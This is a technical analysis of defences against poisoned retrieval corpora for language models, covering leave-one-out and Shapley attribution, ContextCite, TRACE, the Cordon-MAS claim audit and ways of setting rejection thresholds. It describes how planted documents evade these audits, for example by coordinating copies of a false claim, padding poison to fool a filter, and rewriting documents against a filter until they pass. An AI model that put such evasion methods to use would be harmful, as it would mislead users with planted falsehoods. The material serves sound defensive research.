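The problem with similar dates is easier to fix. ContextCite measures how probable the original answer, or a selected part of it such as the year, remains after some text is removed, rather than generating a new answer and comparing the wording. If the probability of "1947" falls from 0.9 to 0.1, its logarithm falls by 2.2, whether the alternative is 1946 or 1931. Rewording has no effect because the words being scored stay the same.

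### Two planted documents with the same date

Now suppose an attacker plants a second document, F, which also gives 1947 and replaces the travel guide. Documents A, B and C still give 1931. The model answers 1947 if it reads either E or F, and 1931 if it reads neither.

Let v be 1 when the answer is 1947 and 0 otherwise:

| Planted documents present | v |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| E only | 1 |
| F only | 1 |
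| E and F | 1 |

The leave-one-out influence of E is v(E and F) − v(F only) = 1 − 1 = 0. The influence of F is zero for the same reason. Removing both documents changes the answer to 1931, but a test that removes one at a time detects no effect from either.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, avoids this. It adds the documents one by one in every possible order and averages how much each changes the outcome when it is added. E changes the answer if it comes before F and adds nothing if it comes after. Each case covers half the orders, so the Shapley value of E is 1/2, as is that of F. The three true documents get zero. For k documents, the general formula is:

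φᵢ = Σ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of documents that does not include i. If there are m planted documents and any one of them is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/m, but leave-one-out gives each a value of zero whenever m is two or more.

Kumar and colleagues describe this as the central known weakness of ZKIP, but they have not measured it. If ZKIP removes the top document regardless of its score, a small change in wording could still make it reject A, B or C.

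The same effect appears in ordinary documents that state a fact more than once. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four models six pages from a long document, with the fact needed for the answer appearing in several places. They covered either the place that a benchmark lists as the source or every place they had found. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the listed source, and 20% to 53% when they covered every copy. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, covering the listed source had no effect but covering every copy made the answer wrong. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, but the effect is large in all four models.

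These pages contained no poison, so the experiment concerns redundancy in general. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives another example, from a system of cooperating models. Three roles had reference contributions of 3, 11 and 0, but leave-one-out estimated them as 0, 8 and 0.

### Removing documents repeatedly or in groups

Kumar and colleagues propose an iterative version of ZKIP. After removing the highest-scoring document, it retests the rest and removes another if its score exceeds a stricter threshold. They argue that once one planted document is gone, the influence of the others becomes visible.

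This works if the first removal hits a planted document. With F gone, E determines the answer alone and its influence rises from zero to one. But at the start both have zero influence, so their scores don't direct the filter to either of them. A random first choice among the five documents would succeed two times in five. If the filter requires a minimum score before removing anything, it may stop without removing a document. With three planted documents, a successful first removal still leaves two, and each has zero influence while the other remains. The code for testing the iterative version is available, but Kumar and colleagues have published no results.

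Group removal is more direct. The system groups documents by the answer they give, removes one group at a time, and has the model answer again after each removal. In the bridge example, one group gives 1931 and the other gives 1947, and removing the 1947 group restores the correct date. Once the groups are known, the model needs to generate only three answers, including the reference answer.

Yuan and colleagues tried a version of this. A model states the fact in one part of a document and lists its key words and numbers. A search finds other passages that may contain the fact, the same model checks each one, and the system covers the passages the model confirms. With this procedure, 32% to 38% of answers survived on three models, compared with 76% to 86% when only the listed source was covered. This was 78% of the improvement achieved by covering every known copy.

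Checking each candidate is important because a number such as "41%" can occur many times in a report with different meanings. A simpler rule that covered every passage containing a key word or number had an even larger effect on the answers, but it covered three times as much text, and only 27% of the extra passages were real copies. The checked version still found only about 55% of the pages that contained a copy. An attacker could try to exploit this by wording each planted document differently, since one undetected copy may be enough to preserve the false answer.

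Group removal requires agreement between documents, but only to form the groups. It still measures influence and cannot distinguish a false consensus from a true one, because removing every document that gives 1931 would change a correct answer just as much.

### Random subsets and ContextCite

ContextCite removes many randomly chosen sentences at once. It creates a number of versions of the documents in which each sentence has an even chance of being left out, and calculates the probability of the original answer for each version. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability, on a log-odds scale, from which sentences are present. Each sentence's weight is its attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, favours models in which most weights are zero, which suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

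Random subsets reveal some of the influence that leave-one-out misses. If E and F are each left out half the time, a quarter of the versions contain E without F and another quarter contain neither. Without F, the answer depends entirely on E. On a plain scale of 0 to 1, a linear model would therefore give each document a weight of 1/2, the same as its Shapley value.

The two measures differ when there are more than two copies. A planted document affects the answer only if all the others are missing, which happens with probability 1/2 for two planted documents, 1/4 for three and 1/16 for five. The Shapley value falls more slowly and is 1/5 for five. ContextCite's log-odds scale changes the exact weights, and LASSO may reduce a small weight to zero. An attacker who adds copies can therefore weaken this signal too, though less abruptly than with leave-one-out.

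Yuan and colleagues saw credit split among copies of a fact when they ran ContextCite on one small text model with 128 random subsets. When other copies were present, the passage that the benchmark lists as the fact's source received about a third of the score it received without them. All the copies together received about as much as a single source without copies. Adding up the scores of passages that agree would therefore recover most of the missing influence.

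Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on text poisoned with prompt injections, which give the model instructions, rather than with false facts. ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. But a ranking always has a first item, even when every document is clean, so this result does not measure the false-rejection rate. False facts may also be harder to isolate than instructions, since they compete with true statements on the same subject.

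### Counting the calls

Leave-one-out requires generating 6 answers for five documents and 11 for ten. Applied to n claims, it requires n + 1 answers, and n can be large. MIRAGE's sample of 20 passages yielded about 51 claims per question.

The table compares the number of model runs for five documents and for 50 claims:

| Method | 5 documents | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 | 51 |
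| Iterative removal, two rounds | 10 | 100 |
| Leave-one-out plus every pair | 16 | 1,276 |
| Exact Shapley value | 32 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Sampled Shapley value, ten runs per item | 32 | 500 |
| Random subsets, 32 of them | 32 | 33 |

The sampled Shapley figures follow a rule of thumb in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which uses ten runs per document or every possible subset, whichever is fewer. Computing the exact Shapley value is feasible for a small set of documents but not for claims, where even testing every pair takes over a thousand runs. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate than the Shapley value.

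Splitting documents into claims also creates more redundancy. If document E gives 1947 in two sentences, either one is enough to preserve the false answer, so removing just one has no effect, although removing the whole document would. An attacker could therefore defeat claim-level leave-one-out with only one document. To prevent this, an audit would need to group claims that agree, including those from the same document, before testing their influence.

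The tests in ZKIP do not depend on one another, so a local model can run them as a batch. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure then takes about as long as two batched answers. Batching reduces waiting time but not computation, so a customer who pays per call would save nothing. Kumar and colleagues also suggest testing only a random half of the documents. With five documents, ZKIP would test three, so a single planted document would go untested in two cases out of five.

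ContextCite needs less computation relative to leave-one-out as the number of items grows. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 random subsets for 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98 removals. Each run is also faster than generating an answer because the model only scores an existing one. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues try to reduce the number of subsets further by using earlier results to choose which to try next.

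Other methods avoid repeated runs. *OmniTrace* (2026) estimates influence while the model generates its answer. On video, audio and mixed image and text, it achieved 77% to 96% of leave-one-out's score for identifying the material that mattered. Leave-one-out and ContextCite needed 16 to 41 extra runs per question. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each part of its input. But attention is more informative in some models than in others. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, a simple attention score came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

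### TRACE and repeated influence

TRACE looks for influential words that recur in several documents, so it targets the coordinated attacks that leave-one-out misses. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients, which measure how much a small change to each token would affect the model's output. Computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, so an operator could not use TRACE with a model available only through a commercial interface.

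For each document, TRACE measures how strongly every token affects the probability that the model will begin with "Yes, the answer is:". It takes the five most influential tokens, excluding punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. A phrase that recurs in enough documents becomes a candidate. TRACE then repeats the measurement with the candidate as the output, and raises an alarm if the same influential words again recur across documents. In the bridge example, "1947" might emerge from both E and F, but the usual settings require a phrase to recur in three or four documents.

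Chen and colleagues tested six small open models in PoisonedRAG's original set-up. At the most sensitive setting, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks on nearly all the models. TRACE took about 1.0 to 1.3 seconds per question on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, compared with 5.4 to 9.1 seconds for RAGForensics, which asks a language model to find the poisoned text. On Qwen-3.5-4B, TRACE took about 9 seconds and RAGForensics took 17.

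TRACE also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer in about 90% of attacks on NQ and MS-MARCO, and in over 70% on HotpotQA. An operator could search for that text to find the planted documents, since the alarm applies to the whole set and doesn't identify individual documents. But the test favoured TRACE, because planted passages made up most or all of what the model read. Chen and colleagues say TRACE becomes less sensitive when few documents are poisoned, and they do not claim that it detects an attack with only one.

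TRACE's greater weakness is that honest documents also repeat one another, so four that give 1931 could look much like an attack. At a more balanced setting, TRACE detected 88% of attacks on three models and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. Chen and colleagues then selected 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on these sets, and in most of the false alarms TRACE flagged a word from the correct answer.

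Even the ordinary false-alarm rate of 13% would be a burden where attacks are rare. If one question in a hundred were under attack, TRACE would raise about 15 false alarms for every correct one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using it to select questions for a closer check, rather than to block documents on its own.

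## Where to set the rejection threshold

An audit withholds claims whose scores reach a rejection threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more planted claims but also more true ones. In Cordon-MAS, a language model extracts the claims, an auditor scores them, a gate checks whether the remaining claims are enough for an answer, and another model writes the answer. Each claim's score is R = I × (1 − S), where I is its leave-one-out influence and S is its cross-source support. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.65.

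### What a threshold of 0.65 can reject

Both I and 1 − S lie between 0 and 1, so their product is never larger than either. A claim therefore passes if its influence is 0.65 or less, even if no other document supports it, or if its support is 0.35 or more, even if the whole answer depends on it.

Yu and colleagues describe the rule as rejecting claims with influence above 0.65 and support below 0.35. A claim must meet both conditions to be rejected, but meeting them is not enough. A claim with influence 0.8 and support 0.2 meets both, yet its score is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64, just under the threshold of 0.65. At an influence of 0.8, the auditor rejects a claim only if its support is below 0.19, and at 0.7, only if its support is below about 0.07. If claims were spread evenly over all possible values of influence and support, the auditor would reject only 57% of those that meet both conditions.

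Support is also discrete. If five documents each make one comparable claim, a claim can have zero to four supporters, so S can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At a threshold of 0.65, the auditor rejects an unsupported claim if its influence is above 0.65 and a claim with one supporter if its influence is above 0.87, but it can never reject a claim with two supporters.

Cordon-MAS has a rejection threshold of 0.65, but it also withholds claims that score between 0.45 and 0.65 from the writing model, labeling them "uncertain". Its working threshold is therefore 0.45, and the claim that scored 0.64 does not reach the answer.

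The following claims, with invented values, show what changes as the threshold moves:

| Claim | I | S | R | Withheld at 0.65 | At 0.45 | At 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted date, no supporters | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| True date, known from one source only | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes |
| Planted date, 1 of 5 other claims agrees | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.64 | no | yes | yes |
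| True date, 1 of 3 other claims agrees | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | no | yes | yes |
| Planted detail that shifts the answer a little | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | no | no | yes |
| True detail, known from one source only | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | no | no | yes |
| True date, 3 of 4 other claims agree | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.03 | no | no | no |

Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.45 catches one more planted claim and loses one more true claim, and lowering it to 0.25 does the same again. No threshold can separate the first two rows, because their scores are identical. Any threshold will work less well if such pairs are common in practice.

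The meaning of 0.65 also depends on the scale of the influence I, which Yu and colleagues derive from the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the claim. If I is one minus the cosine, as in RAGuard's filter, two answers to the same question rarely differ by as much as 0.65. Changing only the date might give an influence of 0.05, as in the RAGuard example, and the claim would pass every threshold in the table. Yet the auditor rejected an average of 86% of the planted claims it received across five datasets. Either Yu and colleagues scale the similarity differently, or the outcome also depends on the auditing model's assessment of each claim, which it is prompted to give.

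### Choosing a threshold without a sweep

The usual way to choose a threshold is to try many values and measure the attack success rate and the false-rejection rate at each. Yu and colleagues leave this sweep to future work. They chose 0.65 by reasoning about the formula, and report that fewer than 5% of claims fell between 0.45 and 0.65. Moving the threshold within that range would therefore affect few claims, but this doesn't show what would happen outside it. They also plot attack success against the share of questions answered, but they vary the number of planted documents along the curve, not the threshold.

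*MIRAGE* sets aside 20% of the questions in each dataset and uses them to search for gate thresholds that pass clean evidence and block corrupted evidence. With the best setting for its main classifier, the gate passed 99.9% of clean questions and 0.2% of fully corrupted ones. The main results use a stricter gate, which blocked that remaining 0.2% but rejected about 13 more of every 100 clean questions. The search used the same four kinds of corruption as the later tests, so the thresholds may be wrong for other kinds.

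### What Cordon-MAS gives up on clean questions

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS with no poisoned documents, using about 50 questions from each of five datasets and DeepSeek-Chat as the language model. The system answered 60% of the questions and refused the rest. About 82% of its answers were correct, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system.

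This comparison is weaker than it looks. The 60% is an average over five datasets, but Yu and colleagues checked correctness on only three. Their table also puts the undefended system at 60% on those three, not 53%. The individual results are more informative (SciFact is a set of scientific claims to verify):

| Dataset | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions | Undefended, correct of all questions |
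|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 74% | 86% | 64% | 46% |
| MS-MARCO | 79% | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| NQ | 50% | 78% | 39% | 66% |

Cordon-MAS gave 18 points more correct answers on SciFact and 27 points fewer on NQ. An operator whose users ask NQ's kind of short factual question would lose two fifths of the correct answers. In return, wrong answers became rare. The undefended system gave a wrong answer to 12% to 30% of the questions, depending on the dataset, and Cordon-MAS to 3% or 4%. (The other answers were partly correct. Yu and colleagues count those as errors when they say that the undefended system is wrong 47% of the time.)

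The risk threshold is only one cause of the refusals. An early version of Cordon-MAS answered 14% of the SciFact questions before three changes to its prompts. Telling the extractor to take only claims relevant to the question raised the figure to 32%, loosening the gate raised it to 58%, and telling the writing model to trust the gate raised it to 74%. Yu and colleagues mention no change to the risk threshold during this time.

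Loosening the gate also changed a threshold, though one expressed in words. The gate had refused to answer when two or fewer documents supported the evidence. The new rule accepted a single claim that had passed the audit, unless the extractor had low confidence in it. Yu and colleagues give no attack success rates for the earlier versions, so we don't know how much this change weakened security, and a sweep over R alone would not show it.

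They also say that an attack success rate of zero on clean questions confirms that the defence has no false positives. That figure shows only that the system did not invent the attacker's claim when nobody had planted it. The system refused 40% of clean questions, and those refusals are false rejections in the ordinary sense.

A defence can also block more clean questions than poisoned ones. In the same tests, TrustRAG, which filters documents by how well they agree, blocked 27% of clean questions and 12% of poisoned ones. On SciFact, it blocked 46% of clean questions and 6% of poisoned ones. It blocked more poisoned questions than clean ones only on FiQA, a set of financial questions. TrustRAG may block more clean questions because a planted document answers the question directly, whereas genuine passages often answer only part of it, so the poisoned evidence looks more complete. A different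 threshold would change how many questions TrustRAG blocks, but would probably not make it block the right ones. Cordon-MAS was better at blocking the right questions. Its gate stopped 67% of the poisoned questions that reached it, and the system refused 40% of clean ones.

### How small error rates add up

In most collections, planted claims are rare. Suppose that 1% of the claims an audit examines are planted, and that it catches 86% of them, the average for Cordon-MAS. Suppose also that it wrongly rejects 5% of clean claims. The 5% is an assumption, because Yu and colleagues do not report this rate. Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are planted, and the audit rejects 86 of these. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 clean claims. Only 86 of the 581 rejected claims, about 15%, are planted.

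The share of rejected claims that are planted depends more on the false-rejection rate than on the catch rate. If a higher threshold caught 70% of the planted claims and rejected 1% of the clean ones, the share would be 41%. With a perfect catch rate and 5% false rejections, it would be 17%.

This problem is hard to see in published tests because they contain so much poison. In one set of Cordon-MAS experiments, about 47% of the retrieved documents were planted. With the same error rates and 47% of the claims planted, 94% of rejections would be correct. An operator who read the rejection log from such a test would expect rejections to be nearly always right, but in normal use six out of seven would be wrong.

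A false rejection matters most when an answer needs several different facts. If four documents give the date of a bridge and the audit withholds one, the user notices nothing. But if an answer needs five separate claims and the audit independently keeps each with a probability of 95%, it keeps all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). For ten claims, the figure is 60%. To keep all five claims 95% of the time, the audit could reject only about 1% of clean claims.

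This calculation wrongly treats the rejections as independent. The claims about an obscure subject may all lack support, so the audit tends to reject several of them together and none about better-known subjects. More than 77% of answers would then stay intact, and the damaged ones would mostly be about obscure subjects. Cordon-MAS had its lowest answer rate, 40%, on HotpotQA, where most answers combine facts from two documents. That result is consistent with the calculation, but Yu and colleagues attribute it to the extractor, which reads each document separately and cannot connect facts across them.

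### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The best evidence on thresholds comes from *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, October 2026). Kumar and Sahaym found that 12 of 21 published evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold in use, and only one measured how well the defence ranks documents. They then tested ten filters on four collections: NQ, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. These filters judge whole documents rather than individual claims.

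The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't involve a threshold, which is both an advantage and a weakness. Suppose a filter gives every clean document a score below 0.01 and every poisoned one a score between 0.02 and 0.1. Its AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would let every poisoned document through.

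Something close to this happened to one of the ten filters, a small neural network that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves. It estimates the probability that a document is poisoned from features such as the document's length and its overlap with the question. The poisoned medical documents were much shorter than the real abstracts. Kumar and Sahaym lengthened them with scrambled words, without changing the false claims, and ran the filter again:

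| | Original poison | Lengthened poison |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| Miss rate at the threshold in use | 0.000 | 0.986 |
| Clean documents rejected at that threshold | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Miss rate if the threshold rejects 5% of clean documents | 0.000 | 0.321 |

The miss rate, the share of poisoned documents that the filter lets through, rose from zero to nearly 100%, while the AUROC of 0.953 would still look excellent. Most of the failure came from the threshold, but the ranking also got worse. Even a new threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents would miss about a third of the poisoned ones.

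The network had learned that short documents are poisoned, so it treated the extra length as a sign of safety. When Kumar and Sahaym retrained it without document length as a feature, it missed only 2.6% of the lengthened poisoned documents. A set of decision trees that used all the original features missed none. The collapse therefore reflects one badly calibrated network more than a weakness of filters in general. However, the miss rate of TrustRAG's first stage on the same documents also rose, from zero to 82.7%.

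Changing the threshold helps only if the filter's scores still separate poisoned passages from clean ones well. Kumar and Sahaym tested Cheng and colleagues' RAGuard (not the leave-one-out filter of the same name) on the poisoned passages the PoisonedRAG team released for NQ, which normally begin with the user's question. When they deleted the question, the filter's AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. A threshold that rejected 5% of clean documents would still have missed 80% of the poisoned ones.

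Easy tests can also make the choice of threshold look unimportant. In 12 of 26 test conditions, three different rules for setting the threshold led to the same decision on every document. On the original medical poison, no document scored between the competing thresholds. The small number of uncertain claims in Cordon-MAS may likewise mean only that its poison was easy to tell apart from genuine content, though Yu and colleagues take it as a sign that most audit decisions are clear-cut.

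These results are limited because each condition had only 40 test questions and used a single retriever, and because Kumar and Sahaym used published templates to generate the poison for three of the four collections.

### What carries over to claims

Length and repeated questions should matter less to a claim-level audit, because extraction discards them. But tests of these audits have their own regularities, especially in the number of planted documents. If every test plants one document, every planted claim has a support of zero. A planted claim with an influence of 0.8 then scores 0.8, which is above a threshold of 0.65, so the audit rejects it. If one of four comparable claims agreed with it and its influence stayed the same, its score would fall to 0.6. The audit would then accept it every time, even though it might still rank above nearly every true claim.

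The scale of the scores can also shift without an attacker. A new sentence encoder may compress the differences between answers and lower every influence. Retrieving ten documents instead of five changes the possible values of S. These changes may barely affect the ranking, but they do change what a threshold of 0.65 rejects. An operator who changes the encoder, the retriever or the model should remeasure the false-rejection rate.

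One of the ten filters resembles a claim audit because it looks for contradictions between documents. It uses a fixed setting with no target for false positives. In Kumar and Sahaym's version, it rejected an average of 42% of clean documents across the four collections, the highest rate of the ten. Judging evidence by agreement can therefore reject many clean documents when nobody has tuned the threshold to a stated false-rejection rate.

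### Setting the threshold by the cost of errors

Missing a planted claim and rejecting a true one are not equally harmful. A wrong dose in a medical answer may do far more damage than a refusal, while a travel assistant that often refuses is of little use. Kumar and Sahaym turn this difference into a threshold using a standard rule from Elkan (2001).

Let p be the probability that an item is poisoned. Passing it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Blocking it has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false rejection. Blocking is cheaper when

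p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false rejection)

The harm ratio ρ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false rejection. Solving for p gives the threshold:

τ = 1 / (1 + ρ)

If both errors are equally bad, ρ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.09. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold is about 0.05. The operator has to choose ρ, because no experiment can measure how much a refusal matters compared with a false answer.

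In one legal test where the scores were not all extreme, switching Kumar and Sahaym's filter from a threshold of 0.5 to this rule lowered the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%. Total harm fell by 38% at the harm ratio they had chosen. An operator who cared more about refusals could have used the same figures to argue for keeping the 0.5 threshold.

The rule requires the true probability that a claim is planted, which R does not give, so a claim with R = 0.64 does not have a 64% chance of being planted. The planted date and the true single-source date in the table above both score 0.90. How likely a claim with that score is to be planted depends on how many planted and true claims share it, and the formula for R contains neither number. With a harm ratio of 1, using R in the rule would reject every claim scoring above 0.5, even if nearly all of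 them were true.

An operator could convert R into a probability by scoring a large set of labelled claims and counting how many are planted at each score. This works only if planted claims are as common in use as in the labelled set. Suppose half the labelled claims are planted, including 90% of those with a certain score. The odds that a claim with that score is planted are then 9 to 1. If only one claim in a hundred is planted in normal use, the odds fall to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. With a harm ratio of 10, the rule would now let these claims pass.

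Kumar and Sahaym had this problem when they calibrated their filter on sets in which 34% of the documents were poisoned, then tested it on sets where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. They attribute the failure to their calibration assumption, not to the formula for the threshold.

The harm from a false rejection also varies from claim to claim. Rejecting one of four claims that give 1931 does no harm, but rejecting the only one leaves the question unanswered. R is most likely to reject true claims when they have little support, which is also when losing them does the most harm. A careful operator would use a higher threshold for these claims than a single harm ratio allows, but this would also help an attacker who plants a claim on a subject with few sources.

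### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from examples, with a guarantee on the error rate. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to the claims in a model's own answers. The method splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score and removes those below the threshold. It aims for every remaining claim to be correct in a chosen share of answers, such as 80%.

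The method needs a set of answers in which people have checked every claim. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold above which all claims are correct. Suppose the thresholds for nine checked answers are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a guarantee of 80%, the method takes the eighth, 0.70, and applies it to the next answer.

If the tenth answer comes from the same source as the other nine, its safe threshold is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth. There is an 80% chance that it is among the lowest eight, in which case a threshold of 0.70 is high enough. In general, for n checked answers and a permitted error rate of α, the method uses the safe threshold whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

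The scores need not be probabilities, because the argument uses only their order. R would therefore work, which makes this approach easier to combine with Cordon-MAS than the cost rule is. The guarantee holds even with poor scoring, but the method then removes more claims to meet it.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the claims left after removal to be coherent as well as factual, because a step in an argument may make no sense without an earlier one. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) applies the threshold during generation, steering the model towards answers whose claims have high scores. It reports more useful answers than filtering afterwards, especially when the claims depend on one another. An audit of retrieved evidence would break the same kind of dependency if it removed the date of the town hall but kept the claim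 that the bridge opened two years later.

All these guarantees hold only if the next case resembles the checked ones. In the example, the tenth answer had to be equally likely to take each place in the order. An attacker has no reason to meet this condition. Suppose an operator calibrates R on known attacks and finds that a threshold of 0.65 stops every planted claim in 95% of the questions. An attacker who learns to write documents whose claims score 0.6 will get through every time, even though the 95% figure remains true of the known attacks.

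Kumar and Sahaym measured how far an attacker can move a filter's scores. They let the attacker rewrite each planted document and test it against their neural network filter up to 500 times. On NQ, the filter's miss rate rose from 3% to 98%. Collecting more examples of the old attacks would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the new documents in response to the filter.

A conformal threshold is more dependable for limiting false rejections. An operator can score clean claims and choose a threshold that rejects at most 5% of them. Attackers have less control over the false rejection rate because they do not write the clean documents, although a planted contradiction can lower a true claim's support. The operator must also keep poison out of the calibration set.

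A filter may reject a different share of clean documents in use than it was set to reject. Kumar and Sahaym set two filters to reject 1% of clean documents, but the perplexity threshold rejected 0.3% and the filter for unusual embeddings rejected 10.3%. They set some of their thresholds using at most 200 clean documents, so the top 1% was at most two documents.

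## When false sources agree with one another

Even a well-chosen threshold fails when planted claims score no higher than true ones, and one extra planted document can cause this. When E was the only planted document in the bridge example, it had full influence and no support, so its risk score R was 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If F, which also gives 1947, replaces the travel guide, one of the four other documents agrees with E, and E's support rises to 0.25. E's influence falls to 0, as in the RAGuard example, so its score falls to 0 × 0.75 = 0. The three true claims also have no influence, so all five claims score 0.

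In practice, removing one copy may still change the wording of the answer, so influence will often stay a little above zero. Support then sets a ceiling on the score. The table shows the highest score a claim could reach if its influence were 1:

| Planted documents among five | Support for a planted claim | Support for a true claim | Highest R, planted | Highest R, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
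| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

With three planted documents, a true claim can reach the Cordon-MAS rejection threshold of 0.65, but a planted claim cannot, however much influence it has. With four planted documents, the audit may reject the only true document. If the model gives the correct date, 1931, from its training despite the majority, that document has full influence and no support, so it scores 1.

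Cordon-MAS's definition of agreement may make this worse. Two claims agree if they name the same entity, their relations are identical or appear together on one of five short lists of synonyms, and their objects share more than half their words. "Opened in" and "was inaugurated in" are not on any of the lists, so two honest accounts that differed only in using these verbs would not support each other. Planted documents often come from one author, so their wording is more likely to match.

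### Coordinated documents against Cordon-MAS

Yu and colleagues designed three attacks against their own audit. In their ordinary tests, 14% of the planted claims got past the auditor. All three attacks did better:

| Attack | Planted claims that passed the audit | Questions the gate judged answerable | Attacks that passed every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted claims imitate genuine ones | 31.5% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
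| Planted documents add contradictory evidence | 57.3% | 68.7% | 32.7% |
| Several planted documents support one another | 70.3% | 82.7% | 63.3% |

The last column appears to count cases in which planted evidence reached the writing model, which is not the same as an attack success rate. Another table in the paper gives Cordon-MAS an attack success rate of 8% on SciFact and 10% on NQ under coordinated documents, against 30% and 26% for a defence in which several models debate the evidence. Yu and colleagues scaled the Cordon-MAS rates from the audit results, using the success rate of ordinary poison, rather than measuring them.

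The debate figures are also doubtful. The same table lists debate at 8% on SciFact under ordinary poison, which matches the paper's GPT-4o result, but the main results, which use DeepSeek-Chat, list it at 38%. The table therefore doesn't reliably show how much better Cordon-MAS is than debate when planted documents agree.

The best evidence of the damage comes from a test that was not meant to study coordination. Cordon-MAS had an attack success rate of 2.0% on a first sample of 50 SciFact questions and 46.9% on a second sample of 100. The auditor rejected all 40 planted claims it received in the first sample but certified nearly all those it received in the second. Removing the auditor gave a rate of 54% on the first sample, so it provided very little protection in the second.

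Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to the questions in the second sample, for which the retriever returned more planted documents and more groups of planted documents that agreed with one another. The poison was the ordinary kind, although they describe the result in one place as collusion. Even in the first sample, the retriever returned 238 planted documents for 50 questions, or nearly five per question, but the paper describes the attack as one document per question.

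Chance in drawing the questions cannot fully explain the gap. If both samples had been random draws from the same set, a gap this large would appear less than once in a million times. The extractor also produced less than one planted claim per question in the first sample but nearly six in a run on the second, which gave the planted claims far more chances to support one another. Whatever the cause, the 2.0% in the paper's main results is unreliable. Yu and colleagues consider the larger sample the more reliable estimate for SciFact.

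### Checking claims against the model's own knowledge

The original auditor's instructions were to ignore background knowledge and judge only whether claims agreed. After the second sample, Yu and colleagues report results for a version that also rates each claim's plausibility from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.3, the claim's risk score is at least 0.7, so the auditor rejects the claim however many documents support it. If all the claims agree on something doubtful, each gets a risk score of at least 0.6, which is enough to keep it from the writing model.

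They tested the check on the second sample and on a separate attack with five planted documents per question, all of which presented the falsehood as a correction:

| Test on SciFact | No defence | Original auditor | With plausibility check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second sample, ordinary poison | 65.3% | 46.9% | 26.5% |
| Five agreeing "corrections", 50 questions | 62.0% | 60.0% | 26.0% |

The original auditor made almost no difference against the five agreeing documents. The plausibility check more than halved the attacks' success rate, but about one in four still worked.

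The check can only catch falsehoods that the model recognises. SciFact covers published science, much of which a model may have seen in training. Both 1931 and 1947 are plausible years for a bridge to open, so a model that has never read about the bridge would let both dates pass. The check could also reject a true finding that contradicts what the model learned. Yu and colleagues do not report how many true claims it rejects.

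### Why the documents cannot settle it

The same five texts, word for word, could arise in two different cases. In the first, the bridge opened in 1931, honest publishers wrote A, B and C, and an attacker wrote E and F. In the second, the bridge opened in 1947, honest publishers wrote E and F, and an attacker wrote A, B and C. Any score computed from the texts alone would be the same in both cases. An audit that uses such a score to reject 1947 would be right in the first case and wrong in the second, and adjusting the formula could not make it right in both.

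The evidence is equally likely in both worlds, so it doesn't change the odds between them. Yu and colleagues make this point about a retrieved set that the attacker controls completely. The point also applies to a mixed set if the attacker could have written either side.

The audit could follow the majority, which here gives 1931. This works if planted documents are a minority of those retrieved, and some defences that judge whole documents offer guarantees based on that assumption. But the audit cannot confirm the assumption from the retrieved documents alone. Planted documents may be a tiny share of a collection and still be most of what the retriever returns, as they were in PoisonedRAG.

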